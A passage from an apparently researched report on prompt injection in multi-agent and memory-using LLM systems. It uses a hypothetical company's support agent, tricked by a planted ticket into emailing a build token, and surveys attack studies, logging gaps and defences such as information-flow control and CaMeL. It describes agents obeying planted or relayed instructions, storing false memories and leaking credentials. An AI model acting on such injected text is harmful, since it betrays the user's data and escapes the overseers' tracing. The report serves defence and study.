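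The experiment doesn't establish this explanation, though, because the researchers also changed the attack text for the team, adapting it to a template from an earlier study of multi-agent systems. Even when the attack was placed directly in the context, its success rate rose from 2% to 58%, so retrieval can't explain the jump, but a better-written attack might explain some of it. The researchers' "nearly 40×" figure also rests on very few successes, since 2% of 50 runs is one run. The difference between one or two successes and about 40 is too large to be luck, but the exact ratio is unreliable.

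The attack success rate for GPT-4o-mini rose much less, from 22–26% with one agent to 36–42% with several. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the model following instructions less consistently. GPT-4o-mini was easier than GPT-4o to trick into running code as a single agent but harder in a team, so a company that chose GPT-4o for its single-agent results would have ended up with the more vulnerable model for its team.

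In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested the same hand-off on 18 models available in July 2025. They tried three ways of getting each model to install malware: a direct request from the user, an instruction in hidden text in a retrieved document, and a request from an agent that had read such a document to a second agent with terminal access. The direct request worked on 17 models, the document on 15, and the request from another agent on all 18.

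Lupinacci and colleagues accurately describe this as models obeying another agent after refusing a user or a document, but only Llama 4 had refused the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 had accepted the direct request and refused the document. The second agent received only the command to run, without the urgent language that the planted document used to pressure the model. Its message therefore contained less that looked suspicious, which fits Chang and colleagues' explanation fairly well.

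A model counted as vulnerable if the attack worked even once across six prompts, each tried up to three times, so these counts aren't success rates. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, a model would be labelled vulnerable in about 85% of such tests. But the difference between the document and hand-off attacks doesn't come only from this generous definition, because the most effective single prompt worked on 14 models through a document, and the most effective one for the hand-off worked on all 18.

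A hand-off between agents can also help the defender. Lupinacci and colleagues gave three of the models a tool meant only for checking whether a network address responds. When the request came from a user or a document, all three models added the attacker's command after the address, and the tool ran both. In the two-agent version, the second agent passed on only the address, and no attack succeeded. When the researchers switched to a file-search tool that can launch other programs, the attack worked again on all three. The capabilities of the second agent's tool mattered at least as much as that agent's trust in the first.

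Standards for connecting agents don't fully solve this problem. Piccardo, Italiano and Martino point out in *The Agentic Kill Chain* that A2A, Google's protocol for passing tasks between agents, checks which agent is making a request but cannot check why. They support their account of how compromise spreads with a hypothetical fraud rather than measurements.

### Models from 2026

No one seems to have published a repeat of the comparison between one agent and several on 2026 models. The nearest evidence is a study of memory, *Hidden in Memory*, by Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026). They planted text in documents to make an assistant store a false memory about its user, such as that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. They then measured whether a later session retrieved the memory and whether the assistant acted on it.

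The next table gives their results, in per cent, for memories meant to cause an action, when the user's later request was on a related subject. The models used a tool to save their own memories. The last column is the product of the other three.

| Model | Stored | Retrieved | Acted on | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0 | 98 | 83 | 79 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5 | 96 | 79 | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5 | 94 | 60 | 4 |
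| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 95 | 89 | 57 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0 | 95 | 82 | 63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5 | 95 | 80 | 67 |

Pulipaka and colleagues also report end-to-end success rates of 3.0% to 66.0% for these goals. Multiplying the success rates of the individual steps gives estimates that are about right at the low end of this range and somewhat too high at the high end, perhaps because the memories a model agrees to store aren't representative of those used to test the later steps.

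The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 are good evidence for the sceptic. The model stored so few bad memories that the whole attack rarely worked, although it was still fairly likely to act on those it did store. In the other five models, each of the attack's three steps worked most of the time, so requiring all three gave little protection.

This experiment also contains a clear case of a shared cause. When the later request had nothing to do with the planted memory, GPT-5.4's system retrieved it only 13% of the time, and the model acted on it in 14% of the cases where it was retrieved. Both rates depend on whether the request is related. Suppose half of a user's requests are related and half aren't. A tester who averaged each rate separately would get 55.5% for retrieval and 48.5% for action, and multiply them to get 27%. The true figure is

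½ × (0.98 × 0.83) + ½ × (0.13 × 0.14) ≈ 0.42

so the averages hide more than a third of the risk. Larkfield's planted ticket would behave the same way if it matched questions about stalled exports and also gave advice that made sense only for stalled exports.

Leong's October 2026 tests of 29 commercial model versions show that a model can appear to resist an attack when it only lacked the opportunity to carry it out. GPT-5.4 saved the attacker's forwarding rule but sent nothing out in any of 40 runs. The user in those runs had asked only for a draft, and the model almost never sent email. When Leong supplied the content and asked the model to send it, the attack worked in 20 of 20 runs. With the same change, successful attacks rose from 0 of 40 runs to 5 of 20 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 0 of 40 to 6 of 20 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The follow-up was small and exploratory, but its results suggest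 that GPT-5.4's earlier score did not reflect resistance.

Of the 29 versions with the draft-only request, seven leaked the data in at least nine of ten runs and 11 others leaked it less often. No Anthropic model leaked it in more than one run in ten. Leong's corpus contained only three documents, two of them malicious, so retrieval was practically guaranteed, and the tools were simulated. The results provide considerable evidence about the later links in the attack chain, but none about how hard it would be to get a document retrieved at a real company.

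Newer models aren't reliably safer in these tests. GPT-5.1 leaked the data in all ten runs, while the older GPT-5 leaked it in one. In *INFUSE*, attacks succeeded more often against GPT-5 (26.3%) than against the newer GPT-5.4 (12.6%), but least often against the much smaller GPT-5 Nano (8.4%).

### Secure components in an insecure system

Computer scientists knew long before language models that a system can be insecure even if each of its parts is secure. The standard reference is McCullough's *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988). Noninterference is a strict form of secrecy in which nothing done by users with access to secret information can affect what users with access only to public information see.

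McCullough worked with a version of noninterference for systems that can behave in more than one way on the same input. *A General Theory of Security Properties* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1997) explains that if some secret inputs are added to or removed from any possible run of the system, changing only secret outputs must be enough to make the result a valid run again. A public user therefore can't tell which secret inputs occurred. McCullough showed that two systems can each have this property while the system formed by connecting them lacks it.

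*Multilevel Security*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, illustrates the general problem with a small encryption device. The device takes two secret bits, H₁ and H₂, and generates a random bit R. It publishes

L = H₁ ⊕ H₂ ⊕ R

where ⊕ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. It also sends R to a secret output, so that authorised users can decrypt the message. Because R is random, L is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the secrets are, and the public learns nothing. Now someone connects the secret output back to the second input, so that H₂ equals R. The two copies of R cancel out, and

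L = H₁ ⊕ R ⊕ R = H₁

The device publishes the secret even though nobody broke the device or changed how it works, and the new wire carries secret data only from one secret connection to another.

Anderson's chapter also gives an example without such a loop. Under US government rules from the 1980s, a system with a certain security rating could handle Unclassified to Secret material, or Confidential to Top Secret, but not both Unclassified and Top Secret. However, connecting one approved system of each type at the Secret level would create a combined system that handled everything from Unclassified to Top Secret. Larkfield's two reviewers made a similar mistake when one approved a tool for reading the contact list and the other approved a tool for sending email.

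Later work makes this result much less bleak. McCullough found a stricter property, called restrictiveness, and proved in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990) that connecting restrictive systems always gives another restrictive system. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, worked out which secrecy properties survive which kinds of connection. Most survive when systems run side by side or pass data in one direction, and failures usually involve feedback. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that noninterference itself always survives without feedback, and gave a way to connect systems that preserves it even with feedback.

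Feedback, the condition that causes most of the trouble in the theory, is part of how agents work. A tool's output goes back into the context and affects the next call, and Larkfield stores the agent's replies where later searches can find them.

The theorem shows that secure parts can form an insecure whole, so Larkfield can't conclude that its system is safe just because each team has approved its own component. But the theorem doesn't show that the system is insecure. It concerns secrecy between users with different clearances, whereas many attacks on agents corrupt data or publish software. It also assumes that the components have been proved secure, and nobody has proved that about a language model. And it deals only with what is possible, so Larkfield can't use it to work out whether the chance of a successful attack is nearer to 0.01% or 0.72%.

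## What each security control can and cannot see

Suppose Larkfield now has a security control for every step of the attack. A scanner checks new tickets, a classifier checks what the search returns, and Dana approves every email before it goes out. The attack can still succeed, and each control's log may look normal.

On 1 March, an attacker with a trial account sends a ticket about exports that stall on foreign-currency invoices. The ticket suggests running a script that lists the build server's settings and sending the results to an outside address, which supposedly belongs to the contractor who maintains the export code. Support staff answer and close the ticket. On 10 June, a genuine customer reports the same fault, and Dana gives the message to the agent. The search returns the March ticket, the sub-agent runs the script, and the output includes the build token. The agent sends the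 customer a correct answer and sends the output to the outside address. On 13 June, the attacker uses the token to publish a malicious release.

The table shows what each of eight controls can and cannot see of the attack. The identity provider checks logins and issues sessions and tokens. Larkfield's update service takes the place of a package registry such as npm.

| Control | What it records | Why the event looks normal | Missing fact |
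|---|---|---|---|
| Document scanner | A new ticket with no malware or known attack phrases | Customers often suggest fixes | An agent will later take the suggestion as guidance |
| Retrieval log | The March ticket among the top results | It describes the customer's fault | A stranger wrote it, and no engineer confirmed the advice |
| Injection classifier | A passage with a low risk score | Genuine tickets also recommend scripts | Larkfield has no such contractor |
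| Tool permission check | A well-formed request to run a script | The sub-agent's job is to run scripts | The idea came from the ticket, not from Dana |
| Human approver | Two emails that Dana approved | One answers the customer and the other looks like a routine log | The attached log contains the build token |
| Identity provider | A valid session and a valid build token | Both come from the usual machines | An agent made the requests under a stranger's influence |
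| Outbound data filter | An email with a log file attached | Support staff often send logs, and the filter doesn't recognise this kind of token | The file contains a working credential |
| Package registry | A release published with the build token | Every release uses that token | The token left the build server three days earlier |

Larkfield already has several of the missing facts. The ticket database shows that the author had a trial account, and the finance department could confirm that nobody has ever paid such a contractor. But the classifier cannot access either record. Making it stricter would be a poor substitute for that access, because it would also flag many of the engineers' notes.

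### How text loses its source

No system at Larkfield records why the sub-agent ran the script. The main agent asked it to run a check on the customer's account and didn't mention the March ticket, so the sub-agent's log shows an ordinary task. The agent that ran the malicious code in the Enron experiment was in much the same position.

Summaries can also remove the source. Suppose the agent saves a note from the June case to run the script when foreign-currency exports stall, but leaves out the ticket's statement that a customer recommended it. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) explains that such a note has lost its origin and appears more authoritative than that origin justifies. Checking the note's wording later can't restore the missing information.

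*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes one test with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, in which summarising rewrote outside content into a more authoritative form in 99.0% of cases. Only 8.3% of attacks succeeded immediately, so a tester who counted only those might have called the system fairly safe.

Agents without a memory feature have the same problem in long sessions. When the context grows too long, the software replaces the older part with a summary. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) points out that this step is harder to guard than a memory feature. A memory manager decides what to store, so a developer can add a check there, but a context summariser has to process everything.

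A document can also influence an agent's action without any of its text appearing in the result. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fake policy email that makes an agent forward later messages to an attacker. The forwarded messages contain none of the policy's text. To connect the two, an investigator has to work out whether the agent would have forwarded the messages without reading the policy, and no log can record what the agent would have done in that case.

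### Dana's name on the attacker's email

The mail server's log for 10 June shows two messages from Dana. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), services often log an agent's request exactly as they would log one from the user. Dana could therefore be blamed, based on the log, for an email that a stranger designed.

Larkfield could fix part of this by giving the agent tokens that name both Dana and the agent. *Bounded Agents* (2026) notes that an OAuth extension can record a chain of several parties acting for one another. *AI Identity* (2026), however, argues that no production system can establish who authorised an action after several agents have passed it on. Both could be right, because a format for recording the chain can exist without services using it or being able to check it.

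Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their environments. They infer that, if the survey is representative, about three-quarters of deployments lack this accountability. The survey doesn't establish that, because an organisation that could trace actions in nine of its ten environments would still fall outside the 28%.

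Even a complete chain of identities would end with Dana, who did ask the agent to handle the case. The chain wouldn't include the March ticket, because identity systems record the people and programs that hold credentials, and a document doesn't have credentials.

### From March to June

The attack on 10 June took a few minutes, but the attacker had planted the ticket 101 days earlier. If Larkfield deletes its access logs after 90 days, it will still have the ticket but may have lost the sender's network address.

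Larkfield can estimate how often this would happen. Suppose the search returns the planted ticket in a share p of sessions, the agent handles n sessions a day, and Larkfield keeps its logs for R days. If sessions are independent, the chance that the log of the planting expires before the first retrieval is

(1 − p)ⁿᴿ

Foreign-currency faults are rare, so suppose the proportion of sessions that involve one, p, is 0.1%, and there are ten sessions a day. If logs are kept for 90 days, there is a 41% chance that the record is gone before the ticket has any effect. Keeping them for a year reduces this to about 3%. An attacker could lower p by choosing a rarer question, but would wait longer for the attack to work.

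Investigators need even more time because they usually start well after the first retrieval. In the Drift case, the thefts came about five months after the first known break-in.

Separate sessions make it harder to connect the planting of the false rule to the later leak. In Leong's experiment, each session had its own identifier, and the software wiped the conversation history between sessions. A tracing tool that groups events by session would therefore file the two events as unrelated cases.

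### Records in different hands

At Larkfield, the support department keeps the ticket logs, the AI team keeps the agent's traces, and the release engineers keep the build server's records. Each team could inspect its own records and reasonably report that nothing unusual happened.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, list six questions that an investigator needs to answer: where the attack entered, how it changed the agent's reasoning, whether it persisted, whether it spread to other agents, why it triggered the harmful action and what damage it did. In their assessment, an investigator using ordinary logs can partly answer the questions about entry, persistence and damage, but cannot directly answer the other three. General tracing tools help somewhat with all six, but a person still has to piece the evidence together. The researchers give full marks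 only to their own system, and all these ratings are their judgement, not test results.

That system builds a graph linking an agent's tools and memories to its reasoning and actions. The researchers used it to reconstruct four staged attacks on OpenClaw, including one in which a poisoned memory from an earlier session led the agent to delete the user's files. They report no detection rate or false alarm rate, so the demonstrations show only that reconstruction is possible. They also warn that the graph will have gaps if the agent's software doesn't record steps such as how it assembled the context.

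The problem is worse when the records belong to different companies. *AI Identity* points out that no standard makes logs consistent across organisations, or even lets one organisation's logs refer to another's. This may be why Cloudflare couldn't trace the source of the invalid token it noticed during the Drift thefts.

### What a joined-up record would need

A record that explained the attack on Larkfield might look like this:

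| Date | Event | Trace identifier | Source of the text | Credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Customer submits ticket 8121 | A | Trial account | Trial login |
| 10 June | Search returns ticket 8121 | B | Ticket 8121 | Dana's session |
| 10 June | Sub-agent runs the script | B | Ticket 8121, through the main agent | Build token |
| 10 June | Agent emails the output | B | Ticket 8121, through both agents | Dana's session |
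| 13 June | Someone publishes a release | None | Unknown | Build token |

The three events on 10 June share a trace identifier. The March entry doesn't share it because that was a separate case, and the malicious release doesn't because the attacker published it without using the agent. The ticket number links the June events to March, and the build token links them to the release. Larkfield would also have to keep all five entries long enough for someone to compare them.

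*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes an audit record for each task that one agent gives another. The record includes an identifier for the whole workflow, the identities of both agents, the permissions granted and the outcome. The guide also recommends logging the token, but its sample record lists only the permissions, so two tokens with the same permissions would look identical. The sample record also has no field for the documents the agent had read. Larkfield could add those documents and a fingerprint of each token (a short value computed from it). It should not log the tokens themselves, because a thief who obtained the log could use them, as with Cloudflare's support cases.

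The source of a text is easy to label when the text first arrives. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) recommends basing the label on the channel that delivered the text and never on its content, which the attacker controls. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) explains that such a label doesn't indicate whether the text is true. For example, a stranger's ticket may be right and an engineer's note wrong.

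It is harder to label what the model writes. The cautious rule is that new text inherits the sources of everything the model read:

sources(output) = sources(input₁) ∪ … ∪ sources(inputₙ)

This never loses a source, but the labels soon become too numerous to be useful. If Larkfield stores a reply based on ten documents and the agent retrieves it later, the next reply is labelled with those ten sources plus any new ones. After a few months, most of the corpus might appear to depend on the March ticket. A system could keep only the sources that seem to have influenced the output, but it would have to estimate influence and would sometimes be wrong.

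A defence that gives less weight to untrusted sources can fail if the system drops a text's original source label. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) examined such a defence. When the attacker sent the same text through a trusted tool and it took on that tool's label, the attack worked 100% of the time. Passing along the original label reduced the success rate to 0%, but the paper leaves building a general tracking system to future work.

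The records also have to survive the attack. Someone who controls the build server might delete its logs, as the thief deleted the export job from Cloudflare's Salesforce account. Larkfield could copy each entry to a separate system that accepts new entries and never changes old ones. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, found little reporting of traces protected in this way.

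### How well tracing works so far

Several research groups have measured how well their systems detect or trace attacks. Cai and colleagues work out afterwards which outside text influenced which tool call. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) uses a language model to audit an agent's actions before they take effect, either all of them or only those selected by rules. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) records where each value in a tool call came from and blocks calls that don't fit the agent's normal behaviour. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) starts with a wrong answer and searches for the planted texts that caused it.

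| Work | Target | Detected | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Influence of outside text on a tool call | 93.5% | 8.0% | 0.25 seconds per execution unit |
| Zhang, Yang and Xu, all actions | Harmful runs | 81.5% | 11.8% | 47,800 tokens per run |
| Zhang, Yang and Xu, selected actions | Harmful runs | 72.8% | 5.9% | 14,600 tokens per run |
| Sequeira and colleagues | Successful injections | 94.3% | 4.9% | Some calls need a language model's review |
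| Zhang, Xin and colleagues | Texts behind a wrong answer | About 99% or more | At most 3% | About 2 seconds per wrong answer |

The tests differ too much for the table to serve as a ranking. Cai and colleagues used 400 scenarios, and in half of them outside text influenced a sensitive tool call. Their program checks the call against earlier outside text, first for copied words and then for similar meaning. If it finds neither, it uses a language model to assess whether the agent would have made the call anyway. It caught every case that depended on copied wording. Most of its 13 misses involved text that agents had reworded several times or stored between sessions.

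Recording only which tools ran, and in what order, is far less informative. Cai and colleagues compared their program with an earlier system that treats any path from an outside source to a sensitive tool as strong evidence of influence. The earlier system flagged 54% of the real cases and 53% of the clean ones, hardly better than guessing.

At Larkfield, even a perfect detector of influence would flag every reply the agent sends, because customers' messages legitimately influence all of them. Cai and colleagues tried having a second model decide which flagged cases were unsafe. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 4.6, kept 89.5% of the real cases and raised no false alarms. But outside text had no real influence in the clean scenarios, so the test gives little evidence of whether a reviewer could tell the engineer's note from the planted ticket.

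The auditing results warrant more caution. With selected actions, Zhang, Yang and Xu's system flagged 59 of 81 harmful runs, but 14 of these counted as detections only because the auditing model's provider refused to process the trace. Without the refusals, the detection rate could be as low as 55.6%. The false alarm rate also rose to 24.2% on another set of runs. The agents were models from 2024 and early 2025, and the harm came from malicious requests or carelessness as well as from manipulation.

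Two of this system's misses resulted from information missing from the log. In both, the agent clicked a button in a browser, and the trace recorded the page element's number but not the button's text. The rules therefore couldn't identify the button and didn't send the action to the auditor.

*Agent-Sentry* gets its source information from extra fields that the model fills in with each tool call. A hijacked agent could fill them in falsely, and *Agent-Sentry* acknowledges that this information can't be trusted on its own. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) avoids relying on the agent by monitoring its network traffic and the operating system. It matches the model's responses to the programs that start and the files that open shortly afterwards. This slowed three coding tasks by 2.9% on average. *AgentSight* also reconstructed one staged injection, reducing 521 events to 37, but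 one case isn't enough to give a detection rate.

Tracing a wrong answer back to its source works well in tests, but someone must first notice that the answer is wrong. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) tries to identify the exact characters responsible, but it also starts from a wrong answer. Larkfield's customer received a correct answer on 10 June, so they had no reason to complain and there was no wrong answer to trace.

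None of these tests covers the whole attack on Larkfield. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that evaluates a complete chain of provenance. Each study in the table stays within one system, so the studies don't measure whether an investigator could connect a ticket to a stolen token and then to a release three days later. They also don't test what happens when some of the logs have expired or belong to another company.

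### Can a control stop an attack it only partly sees?

Larkfield can stop the attack without a complete record by blocking any one necessary step. If the update service accepted only releases from the approved workflow, it would reject the attacker's release on 13 June, even with no information about the ticket. If the sub-agent's scripts couldn't read the build token, the June email would contain nothing useful to the attacker.

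Partial information can also be enough to detect an attack. StepSecurity could flag the malicious Cline release from how it was published, without knowing about the issue title or the shared cache.

These controls work because a fixed property of the request is enough to decide whether to allow it. Dana and the classifier must distinguish a harmful request from a legitimate one that looks the same, and they need the missing fact to do so. Larkfield can fairly easily put fixed rules around its build token, but not around everything in a reply to a customer, so a source label on the material used in replies could help prevent an attack as well as explain it.

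The gaps matter most after an attack. Suppose Larkfield discovers the malicious release on 14 June, revokes the build token and issues a new one. If nobody connects the release to the March ticket, the ticket stays in the index. The next time a customer reports a foreign-currency fault, the agent could send the new token to the same address.

With linked records, Larkfield could trace the build token back to the June email and then to the ticket. It could then list every session that had retrieved the ticket and every note or reply that came from it. Staff could delete the poisoned notes, warn the affected customers and leave the rest of the corpus alone. They could also show that Dana had approved the email without knowing what was in the attachment.

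## Defences that cover more than one step

Larkfield's records could help prevent an attack as well as explain it afterwards. If software checked the source of each value before every tool call, it could stop the agent from sending the build token. Information-flow control does this by labelling each piece of data with its source and passing the label on to anything derived from that data. A rule outside the model then blocks forbidden combinations, such as sending private data to a recipient named in a stranger's text. The rule depends on the labels rather than the wording, so it still applies when a planted ticket has fooled the model.

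### Labels and two rules

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft design that gives each item two labels. The integrity label records whether the item comes from a trusted source, and the confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. When the agent combines two items, the result is untrusted if either item is, and only people on both lists may read it:

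readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

The software checks two rules before it carries out a tool call. An action with real consequences must come entirely from trusted data, and a message may go out only if everyone who will receive it may read its contents:

recipients ⊆ readers(contents)

Larkfield could label the data in the June attack like this:

| Data | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
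| Dana's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| The customer's message | Untrusted | Staff and that customer |
| The March ticket | Untrusted | Staff and the trial account |
| Engineers' notes | Trusted | Staff and all customers |
| The build server's settings, including the token | Trusted | Release engineers |

After the search, the context contains the March ticket, so everything the model writes is untrusted. When the model calls the settings script, the software blocks the call, and the token never leaves the server. If Larkfield had forgotten to class scripts as consequential, the email would still break both rules, because its address came from the ticket and belongs to someone who isn't a release engineer. The rule about readers would also stop an attacker who asked for the settings to be sent in an ordinary reply to the trial account.

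Labels based on authorship also separate the engineer's note from the planted ticket, which a single "retrieved text" label can't do. This works only if the ticket database reliably records who wrote each part. Larkfield would also have to give the agent the customer's message as a separate document, because FIDES treats whatever the user types as trusted, and text that Dana pasted into her request would count as hers.

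But the customer's message makes the context untrusted before the search starts, so the software would also block the export diagnostic and the reply the customer is waiting for.

### FIDES

FIDES avoids some of these refusals by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans. Its software stores the text in a variable, and the planning model receives only the variable's name, which it can pass to a tool without reading the text. The planner can also query a second, quarantined model about the text. This second model has no tools, and the planner can restrict its answer to yes or no, or to a fixed list. A choice among k options carries at most log₂ k bits, so a company might decide that such an answer is safe to act on.

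At Larkfield, the planner could have the quarantined model choose which of three approved diagnostics fits the fault, then run that one. The quarantined model could also draft the reply, and the email tool could take the address from the customer's account. A planted ticket might still lead the agent to run the wrong diagnostic, but it couldn't add the settings script to the approved list.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on the four simulated workplaces in AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES with its rules switched off, and never with the rules on. The guarantee covers data that moves directly from one place to another, so an outsider who can see which tools the agent calls may still infer something about the data that influenced those calls.

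The next table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack. The last column is the simple average of the other four.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary agent with the rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES with the rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

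Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same rules. But it completed 34 points fewer than an agent under no rules, which is hard to reconcile with the "modest loss" in their conclusion. A better planner helps, since the advantage under the rules grew to 16 points with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model.

In many of the lost tasks, the right steps depend on what the agent reads, such as when it pays a bill according to instructions in a file. Over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks are like this, but only 5% of the office tasks. Much of Larkfield's support work would be like this too. Questions to the quarantined model also add calls, which makes the agent slower and more expensive. *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (2026), which compares its own method with a modified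 FIDES, warns that an agent under very strict rules may invent an answer when it can't look one up.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, fixes the whole plan before any model reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model without tools extracts values, such as a name or a date, from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools, and labels every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs policies that allow or deny it.

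The fixed program provides what *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls control-flow integrity. Untrusted data may determine which of the program's branches runs, but it can't add a step to the program.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) measured how much of CaMeL's protection comes from its fixed plan and how much from its policies. AgentDojo's banking suite has 144 task-attack combinations. In 97 of them, a plan for the task would never include the tool call or file the attacker needs, so fixing the plan is normally enough. In the other 47, the plan could already include what the attacker needs, such as a payment. With the policies off, a few of these attacks succeeded (3 of 141 attempts with one model). With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed only 18 of 48 ordinary task runs (37.5%), about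 half its rate without them.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar pattern for all four AgentDojo suites. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, which completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The SecureClaw system, which lets the agent choose its steps as it goes, completed 59 of the tasks but let a few attacks through. SecureClaw's developers ran CaMeL through an adapter, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to CaMeL.

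CaMeL also uses more tokens. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task. In *AgentSys* (2026), CaMeL used 6.09 million tokens, while three other defences used between 2.37 and 3.25 million.

### What an attacker can still change in a fixed plan

Nikolaou and colleagues describe a plan in which an agent reads a message channel, asks the quarantined model for Bob's email address, and sends Bob the time of a meeting. The steps are fixed, but anyone who can post in the channel may be able to supply the address. A policy can block the message at the last step, after the agent has used time and tokens on the earlier ones.

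*CaMeLoT* catches this sooner by checking the plan before any tool runs. Software turns the program into a map of all the states it could pass through, then tests the map against rules such as

AG(call_send_direct_msg → recipient_trusted)

AG means "in every state on every possible path", so this rule forbids the agent from ever messaging an untrusted recipient. If a possible path breaks the rule, the software describes that path to the planning model, which tries to repair the plan. The map treats loops as if they could run any number of times, so the check may reject some safe plans.

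Attackers can also influence which branch runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner has to prepare for many possible screens, so a plan contains 41 tool calls on average, compared with about five on AgentDojo. If an advertisement imitates a cookie notice, the agent will follow the branch for closing cookie notices and click on the advertisement. Policies help little because a click may log in, delete a file or open a malicious site, depending on where it lands. The adapted agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

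A plan can still let the attacker choose the steps. Garby and colleagues describe a task in which the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's planner wrote a loop that could call any tool named in the file. Two attacks succeeded this way with the policies off. Dana could cause the same problem by asking the agent to follow any recommendations in the old tickets.

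Some attacks can succeed using only permitted steps and recipients. If a user asks the agent to pay the bill described in a file, and an attacker replaces the file, the agent makes the requested payment using the attacker's details. A policy could block this only by refusing every payment based on such a file. At Larkfield, a planted ticket could similarly put bad advice into a reply that goes to the right customer.

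### When a main agent instructs a sub-agent

Larkfield's sub-agent creates another gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, protected each one with CaMeL (without policies), and asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email a copy to an outside address. The main agent and the database agent followed their plans because their planners never received the instruction. But the main agent included the summary in its message to a notification agent, which treated the entire message as instructions from its user and sent the extra email.

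The researchers prove that this can happen in any tree of two or more agents with at least one untrusted tool, if an agent can use a tool's result when it writes a later instruction. The system as a whole can depart from its plan even when every agent keeps to its own. McCullough's theorem about secure components left open whether agents would fail in this way, and the proof gives a case where they do.

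Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so data from tools has to be sent in variables, which the receiving planner can't read. For example, Larkfield's main agent could send the fixed instruction "run the export diagnostic on this account" and put the account number in a variable.

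In tests of 949 attacks on each of five models, the average success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and zero with multi-CaMeL. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, running CaMeL on each agent separately lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was smaller for stronger models. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, it was 13.4 points, and multi-CaMeL added less than one point.

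### Errors in the labels

A rule can fail if the labels it checks are wrong. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can fail to label a variable as secret when a program skips a step because of secret data. Suppose a program sets a variable called "rich" to true and changes it to false only if an account balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret, although its value reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL also retries failed plans, and each blocked attempt can leak one more bit of a secret.

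Garby and colleagues therefore designed a small programming language for agents and used the proof assistant Lean to prove that the language's labels can't miss such flows in a single run. With its rules on, their agent completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with policies. Attacks succeeded in only two of the 1,296 runs that were attacked, and both targeted a file with payment instructions.

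The agent's performance depends partly on a step called endorsement, in which the plan explicitly marks an untrusted value as trusted. The planner decides this before it sees the value, so planted text can't influence the decision, and a reviewer can find every endorsement in the plan. But a careless planner could endorse too much, and both successful attacks relied on an endorsement.

*Environment Steering* (2026) does not change the agent's loop. Its software records the agent's calls and data in tables, and developers write rules about a pending call and the records that led to it. Developers can therefore add protection to an existing agent without building a new planner, but the protection depends on the records being accurate.

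### The Rule of Two

Larkfield may find all of these designs too expensive to build. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler rule that a developer can apply with a list of the agent's tools. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties in any session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
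- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

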